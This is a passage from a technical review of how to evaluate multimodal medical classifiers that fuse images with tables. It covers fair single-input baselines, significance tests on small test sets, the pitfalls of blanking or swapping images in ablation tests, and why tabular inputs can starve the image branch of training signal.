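The best evidence on this comes from a benchmark of models that combine images with tables, by Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *VT-Bench*. Its prediction tasks include four medical classifications. For each one, the researchers trained two models on the images alone, three on the table alone and seven networks designed to combine them. These are the accuracies:

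| Task | Image only (two models) | Table only (three models) | Best of seven fused networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, four classes | 0.224 and 0.574 | 0.493 to 0.546 | 0.503 |
| Skin disease, six classes | 0.370 and 0.578 | 0.741 to 0.839 | 0.752 |
| Heart attack, two classes | 0.670 and 0.964 | 0.709 to 0.917 | 0.853 |
| Pneumonia, two classes | 0.677 and 0.719 | 0.670 to 0.699 | 0.724 |

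On skin disease, the best fused network scored 0.752 and TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, scored 0.741. A paper that used TabTransformer as its only baseline could report that adding images helped. But LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, scored 0.839 on the same table, almost nine points higher than the fused network.

The heart attack results vary even more, but they are harder to interpret without the class sizes. If few patients had had a heart attack, a model that always answered no could have an accuracy above 0.9.

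The fused networks beat the best single-input model on only one of the four tasks, pneumonia, by half a percentage point. They also lost on the two medical tasks that predict a number, length of hospital stay and breathing rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fusion, because it uses the best of five single-input models, chosen after seeing the results, and because most of the fused networks contain older components than the strongest single-input models do. Jia and colleagues conclude that these components limit what fusion can achieve. The results show that these particular networks waste information, but not that a better one would gain nothing from the images.

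Jia and colleagues also ran a form of blanking test on the trained networks, replacing the image features or the table features with their average over the training set. Let $\Delta_I$ be the rise in error without the image and $\Delta_T$ the rise without the table. Their Modality Contribution Ratio for the image is

$$\mathrm{MCR}_I = \frac{\Delta_I}{|\Delta_I| + |\Delta_T|}$$

and the ratio for the table has $\Delta_T$ on top. On skin disease, the image's share was 0% and the table's 100% in all four of the purpose-built networks they report. Averaging away the image features left accuracy unchanged, although an image-only model could reach 0.578 on six classes.

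The ratio doesn't show how large the drops are. A network that loses 0.1 points without the image and 0.3 without the table gets the same 25% as one that loses 10 and 30, so both drops should be reported with the ratio. The ratio can also be negative. On pneumonia, a network called TIP became more accurate when either input was replaced with its average, giving ratios of −49% and −51%. The full model's score is therefore not necessarily the best its weights can achieve.

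The same pattern appears in Alzheimer's research. *AT-Attn* (2026) describes a network that combines MRI with cognitive scores from several visits. The network beat a version that used only the scores, and images alone did markedly worse than either. Its comparison with models built for tabular data was, in the paper's words, "more balanced". Tree-based models were the strongest of these, and the tree-based model XGBoost had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class).

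All the table models in *AT-Attn* used the same patient data and the same training and test split, which is the minimum for a fair baseline. A tester should also try at least one tree-based model and one neural network, tune them as thoroughly as the fused model, and use validation data to choose between them before evaluating on the test set.

### How many correct answers beat chance?

Even the right comparison can mislead when the test set is small. Nicolae and Mocanu tested their three-class models on 63 scans, 21 from each group. Because the classes are equal in size, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same number, and guessing gets 21 right on average. If each guess has an independent one-in-three chance of being right, the number correct, $X$, follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{63 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23} \approx 3.7$. The probabilities of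 doing well by luck are

$$P(X \ge 27) = 0.073, \qquad P(X \ge 28) = 0.043, \qquad P(X \ge 29) = 0.024$$

At the usual 5% significance level, a model needs 28 correct answers, or 44%, to beat chance. It needs 29 if the tester would also have reported a score surprisingly far below chance, because the 5% must then cover both high and low scores. The image-only model got 37 right, well above both thresholds.

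A confidence interval is more informative than a threshold, because it gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result. The Wilson interval works well on small samples. For $k$ correct answers out of $n$, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left[\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,\right]$$

The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 37 out of 63 runs from 46.4% to 70.0%. For 28 out of 63, it runs from 32.8% to 56.7%, which includes one third. The lowest score whose interval lies entirely above one third is 29, with an interval of 34.3% to 58.2%.

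Both calculations treat the scans as independent, but scans of the same person are not. The full ADNI-1 collection, for example, holds 1,075 scans from 982 people. When people have more than one scan in the test set, the tester should count or resample people rather than scans.

A label-permutation test suits unequal classes, balanced accuracy and AUC, for which the binomial formula doesn't work. The tester keeps the model's predictions fixed, shuffles the true diagnoses among the patients and computes the score again. After $B$ shuffles, of which $m$ score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

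$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

Each shuffle preserves the class sizes and the model's preference for certain answers, so neither can make a useless model appear to score well. If a model gives everyone the same answer, every shuffle produces the same score and $p$ is 1. For a blanked fusion model, however, a tiny p-value means only that the predictions contain some information about the diagnosis, which can come from the table.

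### Comparing two models on the same patients

McNemar's test asks whether one model is more accurate than another on the same patients. Let $a$ now be the number whom only the full model gets right, and $b$ the number whom only the other model gets right. Patients whom both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to choose between them. If the models are equally accurate, each of the $a+b$ disagreements is like a coin toss, so the exact p-value (capped at 1) is

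$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(a,b)} \binom{a+b}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,a+b}}$$

Suppose the full model gets 46 of 63 patients right and the table-only model gets 40. Let $a$ be the number of patients only the full model gets right, and $b$ the number only the table-only model gets right. If $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 0, $p$ is 0.03. If $a$ is 16 and $b$ is 10, $p$ is 0.33. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader can't run the test from them alone. Papers should report $a$ and $b$, or each model's predictions.

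The test applies to plain accuracy. For balanced accuracy or AUC, the tester can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients at random with replacement, keeps each patient's two predictions together, and recalculates the difference between the models. The spread of those differences gives a confidence interval.

### Why "no different from chance" is weak evidence

A model that gets 21 of 63 patients right may still be better than guessing, because the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 23% to 46%. If its true accuracy were 40%, about seven in ten tests of this size would give fewer than the 28 correct answers needed to distinguish it from guessing. Detecting such a model 80% of the time would take roughly 320 patients.

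One of Nicolae and Mocanu's image-only heads had this problem on real images. It classified 22 of 42 scans correctly when separating MCI from normal, and guessing would get 21 on average. The interval for its accuracy was 37.7% to 66.6%, so the result is also consistent with a head that is right 60% of the time. Nicolae and Mocanu call the effect they inferred from this comparison suggestive rather than established.

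The same caution applies when a blanked model is "not significantly different" from the table-only baseline. To claim that two models are equivalent, testers should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, for instance three percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A test set of 63 will almost never be large enough to show this.

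### What happened when researchers made the comparison

*Is a PET all you need?* (Narazani, Sarasua and colleagues, 2022) shows why single-input baselines matter. The study tested whether MRI adds anything to FDG-PET, a scan that measures how much glucose the brain uses. Earlier papers on combining the two scans had all reported a benefit, which surprised the researchers because clinicians already considered FDG-PET the better guide to Alzheimer's disease. The experiment used no tabular data, but its PET-only network served the same purpose as a table-only baseline.

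The study used 370 normal people and 257 with Alzheimer's disease, and averaged balanced accuracy over five splits of the data. PET alone scored 0.905 and MRI alone 0.866. Three ways of combining them scored between 0.885 and 0.896, so none improved on PET alone.

They then gave the trained networks mismatched pairs of scans. In the network that joined the two feature vectors near the end, substituting another patient's PET lowered the score from 0.896 to 0.597, not far above the chance level of 0.5. Substituting another patient's MRI lowered it to 0.786, a drop of 11 points. PET alone scored 0.905, so adding the correct MRI lowered the score by about one point. The whole 11-point drop therefore comes from the misleading scans pulling the score below the PET-only result. Without that result, a reader might mistake the drop for the amount MRI contributes.

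Narazani and colleagues also trained networks on mismatched MRI scans from the start. The same design scored 0.906, as good as PET alone. This is a useful extra baseline because the network has the same size and structure as the fused one, but its second image contains no information about the patient. If it scores as well as the fused model, the patient's own MRI can't explain the fused model's performance.

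In their three-class test, the same design scored 0.577 with correct pairs, slightly above the 0.541 for PET alone. With mismatched MRI, it scored 0.658 and another fused design scored 0.698. Narazani and colleagues suggest that the constantly changing pairs acted as extra training data. Gains this large from irrelevant scans are surprising and need repeating before anyone relies on them, but they are a reason not to credit every improvement in a fused model to the information in its second input.

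*Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Tanzi, Lian and Cavinato, 2026), a larger recent study, found a modest benefit from fusion in 881 ADNI participants (512 normal, 272 with MCI and 97 with Alzheimer's disease). Its table contained blood markers, age, sex and measurements from tau PET, which shows a protein that builds up in the disease. There were no cognitive scores, so reuse of the diagnostic tests can't explain the table's performance.

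| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "normal" | 0.581 | 0.333 |
| MRI only | 0.649 | 0.577 |
| Table only | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Fusion of four models | 0.703 | 0.660 |

The MRI model's plain accuracy is less than seven percentage points higher than that of a model that always gives the same answer, but the MRI model is far more useful than that when measured by balanced accuracy. Most of the fusion model's advantage over the tabular model came from mild cognitive impairment (MCI), where it identified 45% of patients and the tabular model identified 34%.

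The fusion model classified 28 more people correctly than the table-only model, with a p-value of 0.04 on McNemar's paired test. This was one of four such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would raise the p-value to 0.16. Tanzi and colleagues also point out that the fusion model's 95% interval for accuracy, 0.672 to 0.732, excludes the table-only model's 0.671. The paired test is the better guide, because the interval excludes that score by only 0.001 and the score has its own margin of error.

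Even if the gain is real, it doesn't measure what MRI adds, because the fusion averages the table model with three others, two of which use tau PET images. The table also includes imaging data, and its best single feature was tau PET uptake in regions typical of the disease.

*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one fused design was best at separating MCI from Alzheimer's disease on ADNI, but that no way of combining the inputs consistently beat the single-input models on OASIS-3. It appears to describe much the same experiments as the paper by Brima and colleagues.

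*Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity* (2026) gives clearer support to fusion. Its models predicted the stage of dementia on the CDR scale from MRI, demographic and genetic data. The combined model agreed with the true stages better than models using either MRI or the other data alone, and it made fewer large errors, although a simpler model that ignored the order of the stages had the lowest average error. Age and genes don't define a CDR stage, so label leakage is unlikely to explain this gain.

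### The case that fusion usually wins

*Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 66 studies, provides the broadest evidence in favour of fusion. It concludes that models with several inputs consistently outperformed those with one. Three diagnostic studies on ADNI had an average accuracy of 92.5%, and three that predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia had an average AUC of 0.922.

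Readers interested in the scan need to know how many of these studies left out the test scores that clinicians use for diagnosis. The review's tables allow only a rough estimate, because they list what each study used but not what it excluded. Twenty of the 66 studies used speech or language. Of the other 46, 11 list cognitive or neuropsychological tests among their inputs, and nine more combine images with "clinical" data or health records, which could include such tests.

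Another 14 list only one kind of data, such as MRI or handwriting, although the review was meant to exclude single-input studies. Of the remaining 12, six combine a brain scan with genetic, molecular or demographic data and list no test scores. Some of these have other aims, such as estimating brain age.

One study in that small group supports fusion. Yuan and colleagues combined MRI with genetic variants to distinguish people whose MCI would progress from those who would remain stable. Their method was 85.5% accurate on a separate ADNI test set and outperformed methods that used a single input.

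Yu and colleagues caution that their average scores are best treated as upper limits. They rated 40 of the 66 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, and they estimate that testing within one dataset typically raises AUC by 5 to 15 points compared with testing on outside data.

The review is good evidence that adding inputs usually raises scores on research data, but much weaker evidence that scans help, because the best-performing inputs for ADNI diagnosis were MRI measurements plus neuropsychological tests. A model given both will beat an MRI-only model even if it doesn't use the MRI, so only a comparison with a model given just the tests can show what the MRI added.

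## What should stand in for the missing image?

A blank image often does more than take information away from the network, which violates an assumption of the blank-image test. A network trained on brain scans has never processed a volume of zeros. If its performance falls to chance, it may have needed what the scans show about the disease, or the unfamiliar input may have disturbed the rest of its calculation.

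*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information, from spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement itself. A replacement can spoof a network by making it treat one patient like another, or by pushing it into a state that no training example produced. Only the effect of deletion shows what the network was getting from the image.

### How a volume of zeros becomes a diagnosis

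Replacing a scan with zeros has different effects before and after intensity normalisation, which puts all scans on a common brightness scale. Suppose the software subtracts the training set's average brightness, 300, and divides by its standard deviation, 150. A volume of zeros becomes a volume of −2s, which is uniformly dark. If the tester inserts the zeros after this step, they represent average brightness and the volume is mid-grey. Some pipelines instead normalise each scan by its own mean and standard deviation. For a uniform volume, this means dividing zero by zero, which produces zeros or an error value, depending on the code. A paper that reports only that it "zeroed the image" therefore doesn't specify what the network received.

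The volume then passes through convolution filters, usually followed by batch normalisation and a step called ReLU that sets negative values to zero. For a uniform brightness $v$, a filter with weights $w_k$ and bias $b$ gives the same output $a$ at every position away from the edges:

$$u = v\sum_k w_k + b, \qquad a = \max\!\left(0,\ \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta\right)$$

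Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that filter's output on the training scans, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. When $v$ is zero, the filter outputs only its bias $b$. For example, if $b = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.4$, $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\mu = 1.0$, the normalised value is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. If $\mu$ is −0.6 instead, the value is +2 everywhere in the volume, whereas a real scan would produce such a high value only in places.

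Later layers repeat this on the constant maps they receive, so the image branch outputs the same feature vector $f_0$ for every patient. Because training never computed a loss on $f_0$, nothing made it neutral. During training, the early filters regularly process the zeros around the brain in skull-stripped scans, but the later layers never process a scan with no brain in it.

In a two-class network with a linear fusion head, the score for Alzheimer's disease over normal is $w_I \cdot f_I + w_T \cdot f_T + c$, where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and table features. Blanking the image makes the first term constant. If that constant is +5 and the other two terms add up to between −2 and +2, every patient is diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The ranking of patients still follows the table, because the same constant is added to every score. An AUC that stays high while accuracy collapses is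 therefore a sign of spoofing. A fusion head with several layers can lose the ranking as well, so a low AUC doesn't rule out spoofing.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the disturbance on everyday photographs. The researchers blacked out squares of each picture and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With half of each picture gone, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main cause. Retraining the network on pictures with missing squares reduced the problem. A grid of black squares looks like a crossword and a fully blank scan doesn't, so the size of the effect may be very different in a blank-image test.

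### How much of the drop comes from the substitute?

Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the least harmful replacement. Applied to an image branch, it means freezing all the weights and finding the one feature vector $a^*$ that gives the lowest average loss when the fusion head $g$ receives it for every patient:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g(a, f_T),\, y\big)\big]$$

(They measure loss against the full model's own predictions, and mention the true labels, used here, as a common alternative.) Because $a^*$ is the same for every patient, it carries no information about any of them. A random replacement that is independent of the patient can't have a lower expected loss, since its loss is an average over the losses of different constants, none of which is lower than that of $a^*$. Any extra loss from another uninformative replacement must therefore be spoofing.

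The extra loss caused by the replacement itself can be large. Li and Janson tested parts of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that end with one of two names. For the median part, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the mean value and 17.7% as much as a value taken from another sentence. Most of the importance these parts appeared to have under the other three replacements therefore came from the replacement. These percentages may not hold for a medical image branch, but they give reason to doubt that zeros are harmless there.

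The learned constant also helps to explain the shortfall of a blanked model against the table-only baseline:

$$S_T - S(x_0,t) = \underbrace{\big[S_T - S(a^*,t)\big]}_{\text{table not fully used}} + \underbrace{\big[S(a^*,t) - S(x_0,t)\big]}_{\text{harm from the blank}}$$

Model B, from the earlier example, was 70% accurate with blank images, while a table-only model reached 85%. If Model B reaches 82% with the learned constant $a^*$, the blank image caused 12 points of the 15-point gap. The other three arose because Model B makes less use of the table than the table-only model does. The tester should fit $a^*$ on validation data. The guarantee covers the loss, not accuracy.

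### What each substitute keeps

| Substitute | What it removes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or uniform grey | All image content | The size of the volume |
| Training-set mean image | Everything specific to the patient | Typical anatomy and brightness |
| Blurred average image | The same, and fine detail | Rough shape and brightness |
| Random noise | All anatomy | Average brightness and contrast, if matched |
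| Scan of a patient with the same diagnosis | The patient's own anatomy | A realistic scan and the evidence for the diagnosis |
| Scan of a patient with another diagnosis | The patient's own anatomy and the correct evidence | A realistic scan, which now supports the wrong answer |
| Learned "missing" token | All image content | Nothing, but the network has trained with it |

The mean image is closer to a real scan than zeros are, but it isn't neutral either. Averaging aligned brains blurs the folds of the cortex, which differ between people, so the result doesn't look like any real person's brain. How healthy it looks depends on who was in the training set. Nearly half of the scans in the ADNI-1 collection come from people with MCI, so a network given the average brain could predict MCI for every patient.

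Noise doesn't resemble any particular anatomy, but it has fine texture that scans don't have. The same noise image should be used for every patient, because otherwise the predictions will vary for reasons unrelated to the table.

### Swapping scans among four patients

Swapping real scans between patients avoids giving the model strange images, but each scan no longer matches the tabular data it is paired with. The choice of which patients to swap determines what the test measures.

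Suppose a network adds an image score to a table score and diagnoses Alzheimer's disease if the total is positive. Two normal people, P1 and P2, have table scores of −2 and −1, and two people with Alzheimer's disease, P3 and P4, have table scores of +1 and +2, so the table alone would classify all four correctly. Network X gives every real scan a score of 0, whatever its content. Network Y detects brain shrinkage and gives healthy scans −3 and diseased scans +3. Both networks happen to give a volume of zeros a score of +5, and both give the mean image a score of 0.

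| Image given to the network | X: correct out of 4 | Y: correct out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own scan | 4 | 4 |
| Zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Mean image | 4 | 4 |
| Swap within diagnoses (P1 with P2, P3 with P4) | 4 | 4 |
| Swap across diagnoses (P1 with P3, P2 with P4) | 4 | 0 |

When zeros replace the scan, both networks fall to chance, and a tester would conclude that both depend on the scan. That conclusion is false for Network X, as the swap across diagnoses shows. The mean image can't separate the two networks by accuracy, because the table alone is enough to classify patients. The swap within diagnoses can't separate them either, because each patient still gets a scan that supports the right answer. That swap would, however, detect a network that compares the scan with the patient's age or sex.

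Network Y's score of zero is worse than guessing because its scans in that test pointed to the wrong diagnosis, as the mismatched MRI scans did when Narazani and colleagues swapped them. Swapping scans between patients with different diagnoses is a good way to test whether a network follows the scan, but it's a poor measure of how much accuracy the scan adds.

A random shuffle mixes swaps between patients with the same diagnosis and swaps between patients with different ones. If a share $\pi_k$ of patients has diagnosis $k$, about $\sum_k \pi_k^2$ of all patients will receive a scan from someone with their own diagnosis. That share is one third with three equally common diagnoses and much higher when one diagnosis is far more common than the others. Testers should report results for the two groups separately.

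### Five tests on skin lesions

*iStructTab* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these substitutions on one trained network. The network sorts skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection into seven diagnoses, using a close-up photograph and a short table.

| Photograph | Table | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 85.17% |
| Own | Neutral values | 83.37% |
| Own | Another patient's | 82.38% |
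| Blurred average | Own | 66.40% |
| Another patient's | Own | 53.92% |

The table matters little to this network. Replacing it with neutral values lowered the score by 1.8 points, and replacing it with another patient's table lowered it by 2.8. A separate run with fully shuffled tables gave a similar 82.78%. Even part of this small contribution is suspect, because the most influential column records how doctors confirmed the diagnosis. They are more likely to biopsy a lesion that looks dangerous, so the column partly reveals the diagnosis.

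Ordinary moles make up about 67% of HAM10000, so a program that always answered "mole" would match the 66.40% score. Habib and colleagues take that score as a sign that the table is informative by itself, but their table-only baseline is better evidence. That baseline, a tree-based model called CatBoost, scored 72.05%. The table therefore carries some information, which the network apparently fails to use when the photograph is blurred.

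A network that relies mostly on the photograph could explain the 12-point gap between the two image substitutes. If the network predicts "mole" for nearly every blurred photograph, its accuracy will be about 67%. Another patient's photograph leads it to predict that patient's diagnosis. If it used only the photograph and predicted each diagnosis as often as it occurs, it would match the true diagnosis about 48% of the time, not far below the observed 53.92%. Confirming this explanation would require a confusion matrix for each test.

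The blurred average also has a technical flaw, because the researchers computed it separately for each batch of test patients. The substitute therefore changes from batch to batch and includes each patient's own photograph, which would make up about 3% of it in a batch of 32, the size they used for training. An average over the training set would avoid both problems.

They also gave the network plain grey and pure noise images, with shuffled tables. Its average confidence in its top answer was 0.992 on grey and 0.989 on noise, compared with 0.955 on real photographs. So a tester can't rely on low confidence to show that a substitute image has disturbed the network.

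### Networks that have trained without images

Another way to make a blank image familiar is modality dropout, which means hiding an input from the network for some training examples, as Hussain and colleagues did. Older versions put zeros in the gap. Gu, Saito and Ma (2025), in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, use learned tokens instead, which are vectors that training adjusts along with the weights. If $e_I$ is the token for a missing image and $e_T$ the token for a missing table, the loss for one patient is

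$$L = -\log p_y(x,t) - \lambda\big[\log p_y(x,e_T) + \log p_y(e_I,t)\big]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, weights the incomplete cases. The network practises on all three combinations for every patient, so there is no need to pick one at random.

Replacing zeros with tokens seems to help in some tasks and do no harm in others. Gu and colleagues tested this on chest CT scans and patient records. In ordinary modality dropout, tokens raised the AUC from 0.707 to 0.741 when the model used only the CT to predict lung cancer within a year. They made little difference for detecting blood clots in the lungs (0.797 and 0.796).

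The final clot network scored 0.842 with both inputs and 0.751 with the token in place of the CT. A separate network of the same type as its table branch, trained on the table alone, scored 0.745. With the token, the final network scored slightly above this baseline, so the drop of 0.091 is close to what the CT adds to the table. The drop therefore measures added information and no longer measures how much the network relies on the CT when it has one.

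Suppose an Alzheimer's network trained this way is 88% accurate with scans and 87% accurate with the token. It may ignore scans altogether, or it may follow the scan when there is one and use the table only when the token appears, as it learned to do for missing images. Either behaviour could produce these scores. Replacing each patient's scan with one from a patient with a different diagnosis can distinguish between them, because a real scan never triggers the switch to the table.

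The opposite error can occur if the tester sends a volume of zeros through the image branch, because the fusion head then receives $f_0$ instead of the token used for missing scans in training. Accuracy may collapse even though the network works well for patients who have no scan.

Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda (2026), in *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness*, show how far the handling of a missing input can change the result. They detected 14 findings from chest X-rays and ten clinical variables in 62,071 patients. One version of their network fills a gap with zeros. Another uses masked attention, which leaves the missing input out of the calculation entirely. These are the AUCs:

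| Inputs at test time | Zeros | Masked attention | Separate network trained on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.823 | 0.826 | – |
| X-ray only | 0.558 | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Table only | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.723 |

Without the table, the AUC falls by 26 points in the version with zeros but by only 2.5 points with masked attention. The table is the weaker input, as results from the separate networks confirm, but the larger fall makes it look indispensable. The score with zeros also varied widely between the five test splits, with a standard error of 6.6 points compared with 0.2 for masked attention. The two versions differed much less when the X-ray was missing, so zeros don't always have such a large effect. Some of the difference may come from training, because the two versions are separately trained networks.

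### A score for each input's contribution

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, avoid replacing a whole image at once. They divide input $i$ into $h_i$ parts, such as patches of an image or columns of a table, mask one part at a time and add up the changes in the network's output. For $N$ patients, with $p^k$ the normal output for patient $k$ and $p^{k}_{i,l}$ the output with part $l$ masked, the contribution $m_i$ is

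$$d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\big\lVert p^k - p^{k}_{i,l}\big\rVert_1, \qquad m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all the outputs. If masking the image changes the output by 0.3 in total and masking the table changes it by 0.1, the image's contribution is 75%. The method doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. Because it measures the size of changes in the output rather than errors, its shares can't be negative, whereas Jia and colleagues' ratio can.

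They tried it on three datasets: 3,677 chest X-rays with their reports, 16,266 retinal photographs with patient data, and 444 head and neck cancer patients with CT tumour outlines and a table of clinical data. The image branch was either a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches. The table below covers the networks that used a simple branch for the non-image input. Scores are AUCs, except for cancer relapse, which uses the C-index.

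| Data | Image branch | Image's contribution | Both inputs | Image alone | Other input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | ResNet | 59% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest | ViT | 2% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retina | ResNet | 92% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retina | ViT | 67% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Cancer | ResNet | 65% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Cancer | ViT | 0% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

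Gapp and colleagues identify two cases of unimodal collapse, in which a network relies on one input and ignores the other. Both involve the ViT, one on the chest data and one on the cancer data. Ignoring the chest X-ray did little harm because the report was far more informative, and the collapsed network even outscored the one that gave the X-ray a 59% share. On the cancer data, the collapsed network ignored its better input. It scored 0.605, while the same kind of image branch scored 0.678 by itself, although these scores are rough because there were only 89 test patients.

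Like Jia and colleagues' ratio, the contribution score doesn't show the size of the underlying changes. It also depends on how the tester divides the image. The retina photographs had 240 patches against seven table columns, while the cancer images had only eight large blocks because smaller ones didn't hide enough of the tumour. If several patches show the same sign of disease, masking them one by one may not change the output, in which case the score understates the image's contribution. Gapp and colleagues fill each masked patch with the image's average brightness to keep it realistic, but acknowledge that masking can still disturb the network.

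### Separate effects and combined effects

They also note that their score doesn't model interactions between inputs. A small hippocampus, for example, is more alarming at 60 than at 90, so a good network might weigh the scan differently depending on the age in the table. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, had already devised a test for such interactions in networks that combine pictures and text.

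The tester runs the network on every table paired with every scan, including the mismatched pairs, which gives $N^2$ scores $f(t_i, x_j)$. The method then replaces each patient's score with the closest one that a simple sum of a table effect and an image effect can produce:

$$\hat f(t_i,x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,x_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,x_k)$$

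If accuracy falls after this replacement, the network was gaining something from the combination. Here is a case with four equally common kinds of patient, where a positive score means Alzheimer's disease:

| Age | Hippocampus | Original score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Normal | −2 | −1.25 |
| 60 | Small | +2 | +1.25 |
| 90 | Normal | −2 | −2.75 |
| 90 | Small | −1 | −0.25 |

In the original network, a small hippocampus adds four points to the score at age 60 and one point at age 90. In the additive version, it adds 2.5 points at either age. No score changes sign, so every diagnosis stays the same. The original network combines its inputs, but its accuracy doesn't depend on combining them.

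Hessel and Lee first tested the method on artificial data that required combining the two inputs, and a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. They then applied it to seven tasks using social media posts, and on six of them the best model lost essentially nothing. This held even where that model had beaten a purely additive one, so it would have been wrong to credit the gain to interactions between image and text.

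The method can't detect an ignored image, because a network that ignores the scan is already additive and the method leaves its predictions unchanged. But the first term of the formula is useful by itself as a substitute for the missing image. It holds one patient's table fixed and averages the score over all patients' scans, so the network processes only real images. Some pairs will still be implausible, such as a 60-year-old's record with a 90-year-old's brain scan. The averaging requires modest computation if the branches are separate, since the tester can compute each scan's features once and rerun only the fusion head.

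### Use at least two substitutes

A tester should choose at least two different kinds of substitute before seeing any results. A sensible pair is an image that contains no individual patient's information, such as the mean image or a learned constant, and real scans swapped between patients with different diagnoses. The report should give the score and the prediction-change rate for each substitute.

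When two substitutes give different results, the report should include the difference as a finding. If accuracy drops sharply with zeros but barely changes with swapped scans, and swapping changes few predictions, the network is probably ignoring the scan and the zeros disrupted it. If accuracy stays the same with a missing token but falls with swapped scans, the network uses the scan when there is one but can classify as accurately without it. A fall with both substitutes is good evidence that the network relies on the image, but the size of the fall depends on the substitute.

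## Why can the table keep the image branch from learning?

Replacing the image can show that a trained network doesn't use the scans, but the cause lies in its training. The image branch learns from errors in the final prediction. If the network learns early on to predict accurately from the table, few errors remain for the image branch to learn from.

### How small the signal becomes

Take two classes, with $y = 1$ for Alzheimer's disease and $y = 0$ for normal, and a fusion head that simply adds a table score $a_T$ to an image score $a_I$. The probability of Alzheimer's disease and the cross-entropy loss are

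$$f = a_T + a_I, \qquad p = \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad L = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to $f$ gives $\sigma(f) - y$, the predicted probability minus the right answer. Because $f$ is a plain sum, the same number reaches both scores. For the weights $\theta_I$ of the image branch, the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_I} = \underbrace{\big(\sigma(a_T + a_I) - y\big)}_{\text{shared error}}\;\frac{\partial a_I}{\partial \theta_I}$$

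The last factor depends only on the scan and the image branch, so the table affects the image branch's learning only through the shared error. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for networks that combine sound and video.

Now consider a patient with Alzheimer's disease and an image branch that has learned nothing yet, so $y = 1$ and $a_I = 0$:

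| Table score | Predicted probability of Alzheimer's | Signal reaching the image score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

With a table score of 0, the table provides no evidence about this patient, and the image score receives a signal of −0.5. With a table score of 4, the signal is −0.018, about 28 times weaker. The scan is just as informative in both cases, but in the second the prediction is already nearly right, so changing the image branch would hardly reduce the loss.

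The −2 row shows that patients with a misleading table produce a stronger signal than usual. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 950 have a table score of 4 in the right direction and 50 have a score of 2 in the wrong one. The sizes of their signals add up to about 61, compared with 500 if every score were 0, and the 50 misleading cases supply 72% of the total. The image branch would learn mostly from a small and probably unusual group of patients. If the table contains the diagnosis itself, no patients have a misleading table, so the image branch loses that signal too.

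The table usually gets ahead because it has only a few variables, some of them close to the diagnosis, while the image branch must build a useful measurement out of millions of voxels. A toy model shows what this costs the image branch. Give each branch a single weight and make the table's feature three times as strong as the image's. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a score grows in proportion to the square of its feature's strength, so the table score grows nine times as fast. For a patient with $y = 1$ and training time $\tau$,

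$$\frac{da_T}{d\tau} = 9\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big), \qquad \frac{da_I}{d\tau} = 1-\sigma(f)$$

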